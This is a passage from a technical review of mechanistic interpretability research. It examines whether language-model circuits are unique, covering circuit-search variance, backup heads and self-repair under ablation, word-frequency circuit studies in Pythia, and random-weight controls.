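| Edge Pruning, full output distribution | 226 | 787 | 498 | 97.0% |
| ACDC, values from other prompts | 174 | 608 | 353 | 90.8% |
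| ACDC, zeros | 302 | 6,951 | 2,195 | 87.5% |

The two Edge Pruning rows are the most informative. When the circuit only had to get the answer right, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When it had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the overlap rose to 34.0%. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* treats the second result as only apparent stability, because matching the whole distribution forces the circuit to keep edges unrelated to the task. That may be right, but the increase is also consistent with the first test being weak, since a criterion that covers only two names and not the other 50,000 tokens leaves far more room for different circuits to pass.

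The third method, EAP, estimates each edge's importance from gradients and has no random element. Changing only the names in the prompts, which shouldn't matter to the task, still produced different circuits. But these circuits performed poorly, so the differences between them are weak evidence about how many good circuits there are.

The pattern also appeared in Pythia-160M. Its 20 penalized IOI sheaves shared 39 of 11,470 edges, but their average accuracy was only 79.6%. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result, since more circuits can meet a lower accuracy standard.

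### Why many subsets could give the same answer

The paper also uses a theorem to explain why low-overlap circuits should exist. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. As the number of edges increases, the number of possible subsets grows much faster than the range of possible sums, so many subsets must have nearly the same sum.

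For example, a set of 20 contributions has 2^20, or 1,048,576, subsets. If each contribution lies between 0 and 1, every sum lies between 0 and 20. Dividing that range into intervals of width 0.001 gives 20,000 intervals, with an average of 52 subsets in each. Subsets in the same interval have sums that differ by at most 0.001. If an interval contains enough subsets, at least two of them must have low overlap.

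A small difference in the sum doesn't always change the answer. If the correct token leads every other token by 1.0 and no token's score moves by as much as 0.5, the correct token still has the highest score. The theorem therefore assumes a decision margin, a minimum lead that the correct token has on every prompt.

It also assumes local linearity, which lets the contributions add up, and it leaves out the normalization layers of a real transformer. A linear approximation usually holds for small changes, but keeping a sheaf with 3% of the edges means removing the other 97%, which is a large change to the network.

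The counting argument also weakens quickly as the number of prompts grows. With two prompts, two subsets must match on both, and there are 20,000 × 20,000 = 400 million combinations of intervals for only a million subsets. The theorem's simplified version of GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 removable edges, so it has about 9 × 10^46 subsets. With 20,000 intervals per measurement, that many subsets guarantees a match on about ten measurements. Subsets may well match on more prompts, because real contributions have structure, but counting alone doesn't guarantee it.

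Two circuits can match each other without matching the full model. For example, two subsets can both sum to 3.2 when the full model's output is 10. The theorem rules this out by assuming that a pruned circuit's output stays close to the full model's. Taken literally, that assumption applies to every circuit, even an empty one, so any two circuits would be faithful and the counting argument would be unnecessary. The theorem makes multiplicity plausible, but the case for it in language models depends on the experiments.

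### Whether the search finds circuits or builds them

Specifying a selection of 1,000 edges out of 32,500 takes about 6,400 bits, while the rule for IOI can be stated in one sentence. A search with that much freedom could assemble a new circuit from parts that do something else in the normal model.

Choosing which connections to keep can make even an untrained network perform a task. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020) found that a large network with random weights contains a subnetwork that classifies images as well as a smaller, trained network. Researchers call such subnetworks strong lottery tickets. Nobody had trained the weights, so the subnetwork's performance came entirely from the choice of connections. It would make no sense to say that the full random network had already been using that subnetwork to classify images.

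The most direct control would be to run the sheaf search on GPT-2 small with random weights. If it also produced accurate IOI sheaves there, finding them in the trained model would be weak evidence of how that model works. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports results only for two trained models, so the objection remains unanswered.

Existing results partly support it. Setting the removed parts of the network to zero puts it in a state that it never reaches in normal use, and a sheaf has to work in that state. In the three-edge sheaf, for example, the search cut the query and key inputs of the only attention head, so the head attends equally to every token. A circuit that is sufficient under these conditions may not play the same role in the full model.

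A search that built circuits from arbitrary parts of the model would be unlikely to choose the same 11 edges in 20 runs. Training probably gave those edges a special role, though they might just be convenient building blocks. Removing a sheaf from the full model also lowers accuracy to about chance, which suggests that the model uses at least some of the sheaf's edges. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the completeness term makes the search favor edges whose removal harms performance. An interchange intervention on a sheaf's edges, with the rest of the network running normally, would better test whether the model uses them for IOI.

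### Testing every subset of a chosen group

Exhaustive tests of small groups of neurons give researchers much less scope to construct a circuit, because the rest of the model keeps running. In the two-step questions described earlier, Yavuz found separate subsets of the 12 neurons that could each switch the answer in 3 of 10 successful cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. On the seven questions that all three models qualified for, the counts were 1, 4 and 5 respectively, so the models don't differ only because their questions did.

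In each model, a scaled sum of the single-neuron effects typically accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. This approximate additivity helps explain why separate subsets were more common when the model only weakly favored the right answer.

Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the preference by 0.5. If the preference is 2, any five neurons switch the answer, so the 12 neurons contain two non-overlapping groups that can each do it. If the preference is 4, switching the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine share at least six. The number of non-overlapping groups therefore depends on the size of the preference, even though each neuron has the same effect in both cases.

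There are two other reasons for caution. First, Yavuz identified the separate subsets by comparing the scores of the two answers, without checking the text that the model would generate. Yavuz did check the generated text for four successful four-neuron subsets on the Lion King question in Qwen. All four produced "Simba", but all contained the same two neurons, so they were not separate. Second, giving the 12 neurons their values from a different two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the preference for the right answer. Part of the effect is therefore general disruption, which many different subsets could cause.

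The attention-head experiments by He and colleagues provide the best evidence for uniqueness. For each model, the table shows how often the best set of one, two or three heads, out of the 14 selected, switched the answer.

| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 |
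| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 |

Only one pair exceeds 90% in each of the five seed models, but this means little if the second-best pair scores almost as high, because a threshold can always be set between the top two scores unless they tie. For seeds 49 and 343, the best pair exceeds 90% by less than one percentage point, so another pair could be just below the threshold. The result is more convincing for seeds 21, 81 and 777, where the best pair scores more than five points higher than every other pair.

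The threshold also affects the size of the smallest set. At 95%, seeds 49 and 343 need three heads, while the other three seeds still need two. This size can also change during training. Over the second half of training for seed 21, the best pair fell from 95.8% to 93.7% and eventually rose to 96.3%. At the 95% threshold, the smallest set therefore grew from two heads to three and then shrank back to two, although the model's accuracy on IOI stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

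The uniqueness also applies only to the smallest set. A group of three or four heads that doesn't contain the smallest passing pair could pass too, and it might be minimal in the weaker sense that no smaller part of it passes. A researcher who accepts any set that is minimal in this sense, rather than only the smallest set, may therefore get several answers in these models instead of one.

Different tests can pick out different components, even for the same model and task. In GPT-2 small, the smallest set of heads that switches the answer is 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, while the only head in the three-edge sheaf is 10.7. The three heads only have to change the answer of a model that is still running, whereas the sheaf has to produce the answer with everything else set to zero. The two results are therefore complementary, and one test can have a unique answer even if the other has many.

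## Ablation experiments on backup heads and self-repair

Ablating one component of a running network changes the inputs to later components, and so changes their outputs. Sometimes these changes partly compensate for the ablation, an effect researchers call self-repair. The IOI study's observation of self-repair was the first evidence that a language model might have more than one way to do a task.

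### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

The last step of the IOI circuit depends mainly on three attention heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which Wang and colleagues call name movers. At the end of the sentence, these heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check whether they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

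Normally the logit of the right name (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) is 3.56 higher than that of the wrong name. Removing all three name movers reduced this margin by only 5%, even though it should have ruined the model's performance. Other heads that had contributed little before became the main contributors, and Wang and colleagues named eight of them backup name movers.

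Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the repeated name, and one attends to the second "John" and writes negatively. The researchers kept heads with an effect above 2% that didn't already belong to another group, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Some of the recovery came from outside the group. Head 10.7, which normally lowers the right name's score, raised it slightly after the ablation.

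Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the same three heads, which reduced the margin of 2.57 by 0.28, or about 11%. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. One-at-a-time ablation therefore underestimates how much the model depends on these heads as a group.

### Direct and total effects

The name movers may have supplied more than 5% of the margin, because the 5% loss measures their total effect, not their direct effect. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's logit, with every other component held fixed. Its total effect also includes the changes that its removal causes in later components.

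Suppose a head adds 3 to the correct answer's logit. When a researcher ablates the head, later components add 2 more than before, so the logit falls by only 1. The head has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 1. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect, which here is −1 − (−3) = 2.

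The direct effect measures what the head contributes while the network is intact, and the total effect measures how much worse the output would be without it. Neither number is the head's true importance. A circuit search that ranks components by total effect could leave out a head that writes most of the answer.

### How much of the loss returns

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In some cases a later attention layer increased its contribution, which they called the Hydra effect.

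At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct loss explained 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from MLP blocks that lowered the answer's score less than they had before the ablation, and very little came from other attention layers. The 70% figure combines both kinds of compensation, so it doesn't measure the contribution of backup heads alone.

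Wang and colleagues had suggested that self-repair might result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. The study found self-repair in a Chinchilla model that DeepMind had trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it, although dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda then ablated individual heads on ordinary text instead of a narrow task, using up to a million tokens for each of several models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the compensation exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model predicted the right token better without the head. They concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all the self-repair they observed.

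### Where the compensation comes from

Part of it is a side effect of arithmetic. Before a transformer calculates its logits, a normalization layer divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the new factor S′ is smaller too and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the resulting change for a head with nothing but normalization after it, where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect:

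Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Normalization alone offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Across many layers, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

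A second cause of self-repair is that removing a head stops later neurons from erasing part of its effect. Suppose a head adds 3 to the answer's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 1. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often did much of the repair, but different neurons did so on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

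This kind of opposition seems to be common in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's outputs in five of seven model families. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When the output was removed, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing signal, most strongly in early layers. A loss of opposition alone can't explain this, because it would only bring the next layer's contribution in that direction back to about zero. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup heads in the IOI circuit.

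The remaining cause is later attention heads that respond to the missing signal. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a name mover may also signal that the name no longer needs moving, and that a later head moves the name if this signal is missing. In support, they found that the backup heads started moving names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that backup heads can respond indirectly to the removal of other heads. In Pythia-410M, removing retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text, increased the contribution of selected backup heads. Blocking only the direct input from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not produce this increase. Something between them must therefore carry at least part of the signal, so a diagram with a single arrow from each retrieval head to its backup would be wrong.

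Only this last cause gives the network another way to produce the answer. Rescaling and released erasure can make the total effect of ablation small even if only the ablated head performed its function. A large amount of self-repair is therefore weak evidence of degeneracy until researchers know which components changed and how.

### A switch or a standing response

The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this idea by weakening a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for about half of its true-or-false verdict. They then moved those neurons' activations in steps from their normal value (λ = 1) through the midpoint (λ = 0) to their value on the opposite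 statement (λ = −1).

A switch would stay at its resting level until the signal became weak enough, then jump or start to rise. The researchers instead found that a later unit's contribution E roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution at the midpoint and γ is the slope. If own is −0.5 and γ is −1.5, the unit contributes −2 when the signal is intact and −0.5 when it is gone. In an ablation experiment, this increase of 1.5 would count as self-repair, even though the unit was active all along. Of the 81 units tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative, the sign that produces self-repair. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the law, all with negative slopes.

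Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, the release of existing opposition. The evidence for a gradual response is good, since lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted held-out values. But a negative slope doesn't prove opposition. If own is 1.5 and γ is −1.5, the unit contributes nothing while the signal is intact and 1.5 when it is gone, exactly as an idle backup would. The units featured in each model did oppose the verdict at rest, but the researchers chose candidates whose outputs related to truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other components.

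They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two results may not conflict, because changing one or two neurons probably alters the size of the residual stream much less than replacing a whole head's output.

### Idle backups and active parallel routes

An idle backup contributes to the task only when another component fails, whereas parallel routes contribute at the same time. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* claims that its low-overlap sheaves are parallel routes. A network with either can still answer correctly after an ablation, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

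In a freezing test, the researcher ablates the primary head while holding the other component at the value it had in the intact network. The table gives made-up numbers for a primary head with a direct effect of 3.

| Other component | Its contribution before ablation | Its contribution after ablation | Fall in the logit | Fall if the other component is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle backup | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
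| Opposing neuron | −2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Active parallel route | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Freezing the parallel route has no effect, because its contribution never changed. Freezing can't distinguish an idle backup from an opposing neuron, but measuring their contributions before the ablation can. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from the IOI circuit and froze the later heads that their method had identified as backups, the margin fell sharply. The recovery must therefore have depended on a change in those heads, not only on routes whose contributions stayed the same.

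Idle backups are hard to find. For example, suppose a unit computes ReLU(1 − 2p), where p is the primary head's output. When p is 1, the unit outputs 0, and small changes in p leave it at 0. When p is 0, it outputs 1. In the intact network, this unit looks the same as one that does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on each unit's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact network can always distinguish the two.

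Their method measures how much the effect of ablating each head grows after the name movers are removed. It ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%, worse than chance. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

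Whether a head is idle also depends on the text. Rushing and Nanda observed the backup name movers moving names on ordinary text with all other heads intact, so heads that act as backups on IOI prompts may be primary heads on other text.

### Which heads belong in the circuit

A researcher who wants to know what GPT-2 small does on ordinary IOI prompts has good reason to leave out the backup heads. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit without the backups or the heads that write against the right name. Its margin was within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, closer than that of their published circuit, which was off by 0.46.

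The ranking reverses under the completeness test, because removing the name movers leaves the smaller circuit with no heads to copy the name, while the real model still answers correctly. When Gong and colleagues added the heads they had found to an incomplete IOI circuit, their measure of this mismatch fell from 0.47 to 0.24. The two circuits are complementary if the purpose of each is stated, and they conflict only if both are presented as the full mechanism.

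The type of ablation can also change whether a head is classed as helpful or harmful. Rushing and Nanda found a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M that directly raised the right token's logit, yet setting its output to zero sometimes raised that logit further, because of rescaling by normalization. A search based on zero ablation could class this head as harmful, while one that holds normalization fixed would class it as helpful. As with Yavuz's capital-city neurons, the disagreement comes from the test and gives no reason to think the model has two mechanisms.

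Ablation changes the network being explained, and Rushing and Nanda warn that training did not optimize the model to behave sensibly in the states that result. Replacing a head's output with its value from another prompt keeps activations closer to normal than replacing it with zeros, but the resulting combination may still never occur naturally. Ablating the name movers therefore shows what GPT-2's backup heads can do, but finding out what they contribute on an ordinary prompt requires measurements on the intact model.

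Ablation also can't show that a list of backup heads is complete, because each experiment tests only the set of heads the researcher chose to remove. Gong and colleagues found heads that matter once three particular heads are missing, and removing those as well might reveal others. Undiscovered backups are a practical worry for anyone trying to delete a harmful mechanism.

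## Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

When two searches of one network return different circuits, the network may contain two mechanisms, the test may be too weak to reject one of the circuits, or the search may be noisy. Researchers can't tell which is true from the circuits alone, but they can learn more by repeating a search while changing one thing at a time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varies word frequency to test whether circuits found with rare words do different things from those found with common words.

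### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

The task is to continue a repeated sequence. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should output the sixth word. The same rule applies whether the words are common or rare.

The researchers used Pythia models because their training data is public, so anyone can count how often each word occurs in it. They made four frequency bands of 703 words each, with matching word lengths, plus a control condition that drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times on fresh prompts for each of the five conditions in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

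The circuits seem to specialize only slightly. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges than circuits for common words, and two circuits from the same band overlapped more than two from different bands, though the difference in overlap was tiny. The circuits also worked almost as well on other conditions as on their own.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
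|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 88% | 86% |

The overlap between searches on the same band gives a baseline for noise. In Pythia-1.4B, two searches on the same band disagreed about more than 60% of the edges, and searches on different bands disagreed about only two percentage points more. A researcher who ran one search per band would have found very different circuits and could easily have attributed the difference to word frequency.

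Pythia-1.4B is the one exception to the pattern in the averages. Its circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but its circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words. The researchers attribute this to size, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges of the smaller ones. That is plausible, because the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models on a second task, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger. Even so, circuits that get more than a quarter of the other group's prompts wrong are hard to call interchangeable.

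The circuits also have a common core. The edges found in all five conditions didn't match the full circuit's accuracy on their own, reaching only 14% of it in Pythia-1.4B. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. About 90% of the edges found in a single condition appeared in only one of that condition's three searches, which is what noise would produce.

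The components in the core fit the task. Copying a sequence usually takes two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head records at each position which word came just before, and an induction head uses this record to find the earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. In Pythia-1B, the core common to all conditions included every head that the researchers labeled as an induction head, and in Pythia-410M it included seven of eight.

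Another experiment added a band's edges to this core and measured how much accuracy rose. The gain on other bands was 81% of the gain on the band itself in the smallest model and 97% in the largest. The researchers describe the added edges as unique to one band, but in all five models these edges raised accuracy from the core's level to the full circuit's, so they probably included all of the circuit's edges outside the core. If so, the experiment again measures how well whole circuits transfer, and should not count as separate evidence.

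A second set of 75 circuits, for choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, gave a similar result. Transfer between bands was 94% to 99%, and edges found in most conditions recovered nearly all of the accuracy.

The study also found that a common way of testing circuits can hide such differences. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component with at least one edge in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. Under this lenient test, the accuracy of the core common to all conditions rose by 22 points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B, from about 12% to about 97%. The full circuits had less room to improve. Still, a test on which such an incomplete set of edges scores nearly 100% can't distinguish between circuits that use the same components.

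### What transfer can rule out

The researchers also needed to show that their method would detect two mechanisms if a network had them. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue meant "find the earlier occurrence of this word and copy what followed it", and the other meant "ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table". Seven learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the last three layers disrupted the copying but not the memorized answers, and disabling the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse.

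The circuit search, run separately, detected the split in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

This control is easier than the problem it stands in for, because the two rules require different answers, so a copying circuit is bound to fail on prompts that need the table. If a network instead had two redundant mechanisms for the same rule, like C1 and C2 in the toy case described earlier, a circuit with only C1 and a circuit with only C2 would both answer every prompt correctly, and transfer between them would be perfect. Good transfer between frequency bands therefore shows that the circuits are not specialized, but it doesn't show that they are one mechanism.

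The researchers accept this point. They treat their results as direct evidence that the search is unstable and that several subgraphs are valid, but only as consistent with a model that has several independent pathways. In their view, only targeted ablation of several circuits could provide specific evidence for such pathways. The title *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* makes a stronger claim than that.

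The best evidence for a single mechanism comes from removing circuits. Removing any one of the 75 copying circuits from its model reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less, and to zero in 69 cases. A second complete mechanism outside the circuit would have kept the model working. This rules out mechanisms with no edges in common, but two mechanisms could still share some essential edges and differ elsewhere.

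The interchange interventions are less convincing. In models with at least 160 million parameters, IIA was 94% or higher even when the two prompts came from different bands. But each intervention swapped the whole residual stream at the final token, and the reported IIA is from the best layer, which was always one of the last three. That late in the model, the residual stream probably contains the answer itself, so the output would follow the source prompt whichever mechanism produced it.

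The study could also miss small effects. The smallest own-band advantage it had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers did find an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, but it disappeared when they used zero ablation, so they conclude that the original ablation method probably created it. However, zero ablation reduced accuracy almost to zero in the three largest models, so an advantage had little chance to appear there. The circuits also don't distinguish between token positions, so the study couldn't detect whether two bands use the same edge at different positions.

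### Noise in gradient-based searches

The 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, which is why many researchers use faster approximations. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) estimates how the output would change if an edge carried its value from a corrupted prompt. It multiplies the difference between the edge's original and corrupted values by the gradient of the output, averaged over several points between the corrupted and original inputs. This scores all edges at once, and researchers keep the highest-scoring ones.

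*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats the resulting circuit as a statistical estimate and measures its variance. On IOI, the average overlap between pairs of circuits was 89% in GPT-2 small, 88% in Llama-3.2-1B and 74% in its instruction-trained version. On Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes a range of years with a later year, overlap was lower in the base Llama model (64%) than in the instruction-trained one (85%). Neither Llama model was more stable on both tasks, so a researcher has to measure the variance for each combination of model and task.

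The Greater-Than circuits in the base Llama model had the lowest overlap and differed in a third of their edges, yet their error averaged 0.22 and typically varied by only about 4% of that value. A steady error is therefore not evidence that the search has found a stable circuit. It also doesn't show that the circuits compute the same thing, since two circuits can have equal error rates and make different mistakes.

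The effect of an edge differs between inputs even when researchers measure it exactly by ablating the edge, so approximation does not cause all of the variation. The gradient estimates from EAP, the simpler version of the method, had a smaller average and spread than the exact effects, but their spread was larger relative to their average. The approximation therefore adds noise to differences that may be real, because an edge can matter for one prompt and not for another.

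Differences between circuits found by different methods are harder to interpret. In the copying study, EAP-IG circuits overlapped with ACDC circuits of the same size by 28% to 60%. But in the models above 160 million parameters, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. Much of the difference is therefore between a working circuit and a failed one, which is weak evidence about how many working circuits exist.

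### Stable components and unstable connections

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Michael Li and Nishant Subramani, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Across six tasks and five models, they extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task by keeping the 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks with the highest EAP-IG scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components found in at least half of the examples' circuits. In the median case, 88.6% of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. When they used individual neurons instead of whole components, the figure was 3.9%.

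The stable components were not specific to their task. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. A second attribution method, relevance patching, gave a gap of 5.4 points. Circuits differed more between methods than between tasks. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23%, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

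Part of the consistency comes from having few components to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so a circuit with 10% of them has 23. Of the 234, 26 are MLP blocks. In the Gemma models, MLP blocks made up well over 90% of the EAP-IG circuits. If all 23 components were MLP blocks, any two such circuits would share at least 20.

These results are consistent with the instability of edges in the copying study, because circuits can share all their components without sharing any edges. For example, if each of four components, a, b, c and d, can send its output to any later one, one circuit could use the edges a→b, b→c and c→d, and another could use a→c, a→d and b→d. Both circuits use all four components but share no edges. Real models allow many more such combinations because they have far more edges than components. The computational graph of Pythia-410M has 384 attention heads and 24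 MLP blocks, but 80,581 edges. The lenient test described above doesn't detect differences in edges between these components, because it keeps every outgoing edge of the selected components.

In the neuron results, ablating a task's own neurons did much more damage than ablating another task's, so the neurons were specific to their task even though few of them recurred from one example to the next. The examples differ in content, and an addition problem may well use different neurons when the numbers change. If so, the neuron circuits are complementary descriptions of different inputs, and they would be rival explanations only if they disagreed about the same input.

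### Twelve neurons that pass the usual checks

Ablating Li and Subramani's component circuits did more damage than ablating random components, but the circuits were not specific to the task. Yavuz found a similar problem in the group of 12 Qwen3-0.6B neurons described earlier. These neurons mattered when they were set to zero, but not when they were given their values from other capital questions.

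The group would have passed most of the checks that researchers normally run. Zeroing it did far more damage than zeroing random neurons, and the summed effects of its individual neurons explained 99% of the variation between subsets. The ranking of the subsets barely changed when Yavuz rephrased the questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the group reduced the preference by 24%, compared with 27% on the original ones.

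The neurons transferred so well because their activations were nearly the same on every question. On a typical question, a neuron's activation differed by 0.12 from its average over the other questions, compared with a typical activation size of 2.53. One neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten original questions, and still did after Yavuz swapped the order of the two answer options. The model apparently needs this nearly constant signal to answer in the required format, so deleting it harms performance even if it contains no information about Paris.

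On eight of the ten questions, the group contained two separate subsets that could each produce at least half of its effect, so a count based on zero ablation would suggest two mechanisms for recalling capitals. The exchange with other questions gives no evidence that either subset recalls a capital. Yavuz recommends this kind of content-matched control in addition to random neurons. The neurons selected for his two-step questions passed this control to a greater degree, with a median effect of 1.5 to 1.9 times the model's preference on their own question and 0.09 to 0.18 times on others.

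### Random networks as a control

A stricter control applies the whole method to a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes such a test, similar to one neuroscientists ran in 2009. They put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose signals seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had deliberately left out the statistical correction for testing many regions at once.

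The researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights. If k of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). If none of 100 copies scores as well, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper's experiments test probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. At every layer of BERT, a probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but its performance was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from that of probes on 100 randomized copies. For parts of speech, probes on BERT beat those on the randomized copies only at the middle layers. Random layers still pass on much information about the input words, and a probe can pick this up even though the network has computed nothing useful.

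Some findings pass the test. The researchers also used probes to predict the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M. Probes on the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and passing the embeddings through randomized layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and by the end of the network they clearly outperformed the randomized layers.

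These experiments don't cover circuits. For circuits, the paper relies on Méloux and colleagues' small networks, where exhaustive searches found explanations even with random weights, and on a proof that alignment methods can also find explanations in random networks if nothing restricts the map from activations to variables. A random control is good at exposing weak tests, but it can't detect degeneracy, because if a trained network really contained two mechanisms, both could beat every random copy.

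### The dispute over subspace patching

An interchange intervention can replace just part of a component's activations. In subspace patching, researchers treat the activations as a point in space and change only its position along one direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find directions along which such changes have the desired effect.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that the effect of changing an activation along a direction can be misleading. The direction may combine a part that tracks the variable but does not affect the output with a part that affects the output but is normally inactive. The change then switches on a dormant pathway.

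In one example, a network with three hidden units takes an input x, computes h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and outputs 2·h2 + h3. The output formula doesn't include h1, and h2 is always 0, so the output comes entirely from h3.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 3. A researcher patches the direction that raises h1 and h2 by equal amounts, by replacing the average of the two units with its value on the source input. The average is 0.5 on the base and 1.5 on the source, so both units rise by 1. The hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2·1 + 1 = 3, the same as the source input would give. The same calculation works for every pair of inputs, so the direction has a perfect IIA. Patching h3 also has a perfect IIA, but only h3 is part of the normal computation.

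Patching either half of the misleading direction alone has no effect, because the output does not depend on h1, and h2 is 0 on both inputs. A researcher can therefore expose the problem by removing the part of the direction that does not affect later layers and repeating the test.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion is too broad and show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They also argue that the illusions reported in real models result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

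The three-unit network proves that a subspace patch can succeed even if the model doesn't normally use the subspace, and the reply doesn't refute this. But a direction found by training will rarely lie entirely within the subspace that affects later layers, so finding a component with no effect is weak evidence of an illusion. How often DAS finds dormant pathways in practice remains disputed. When it does, the extra explanation comes from a weak test, because the patch can produce activations that no natural input does, such as h2 = 1 with matching values of h1 and h3 in the three-unit network.

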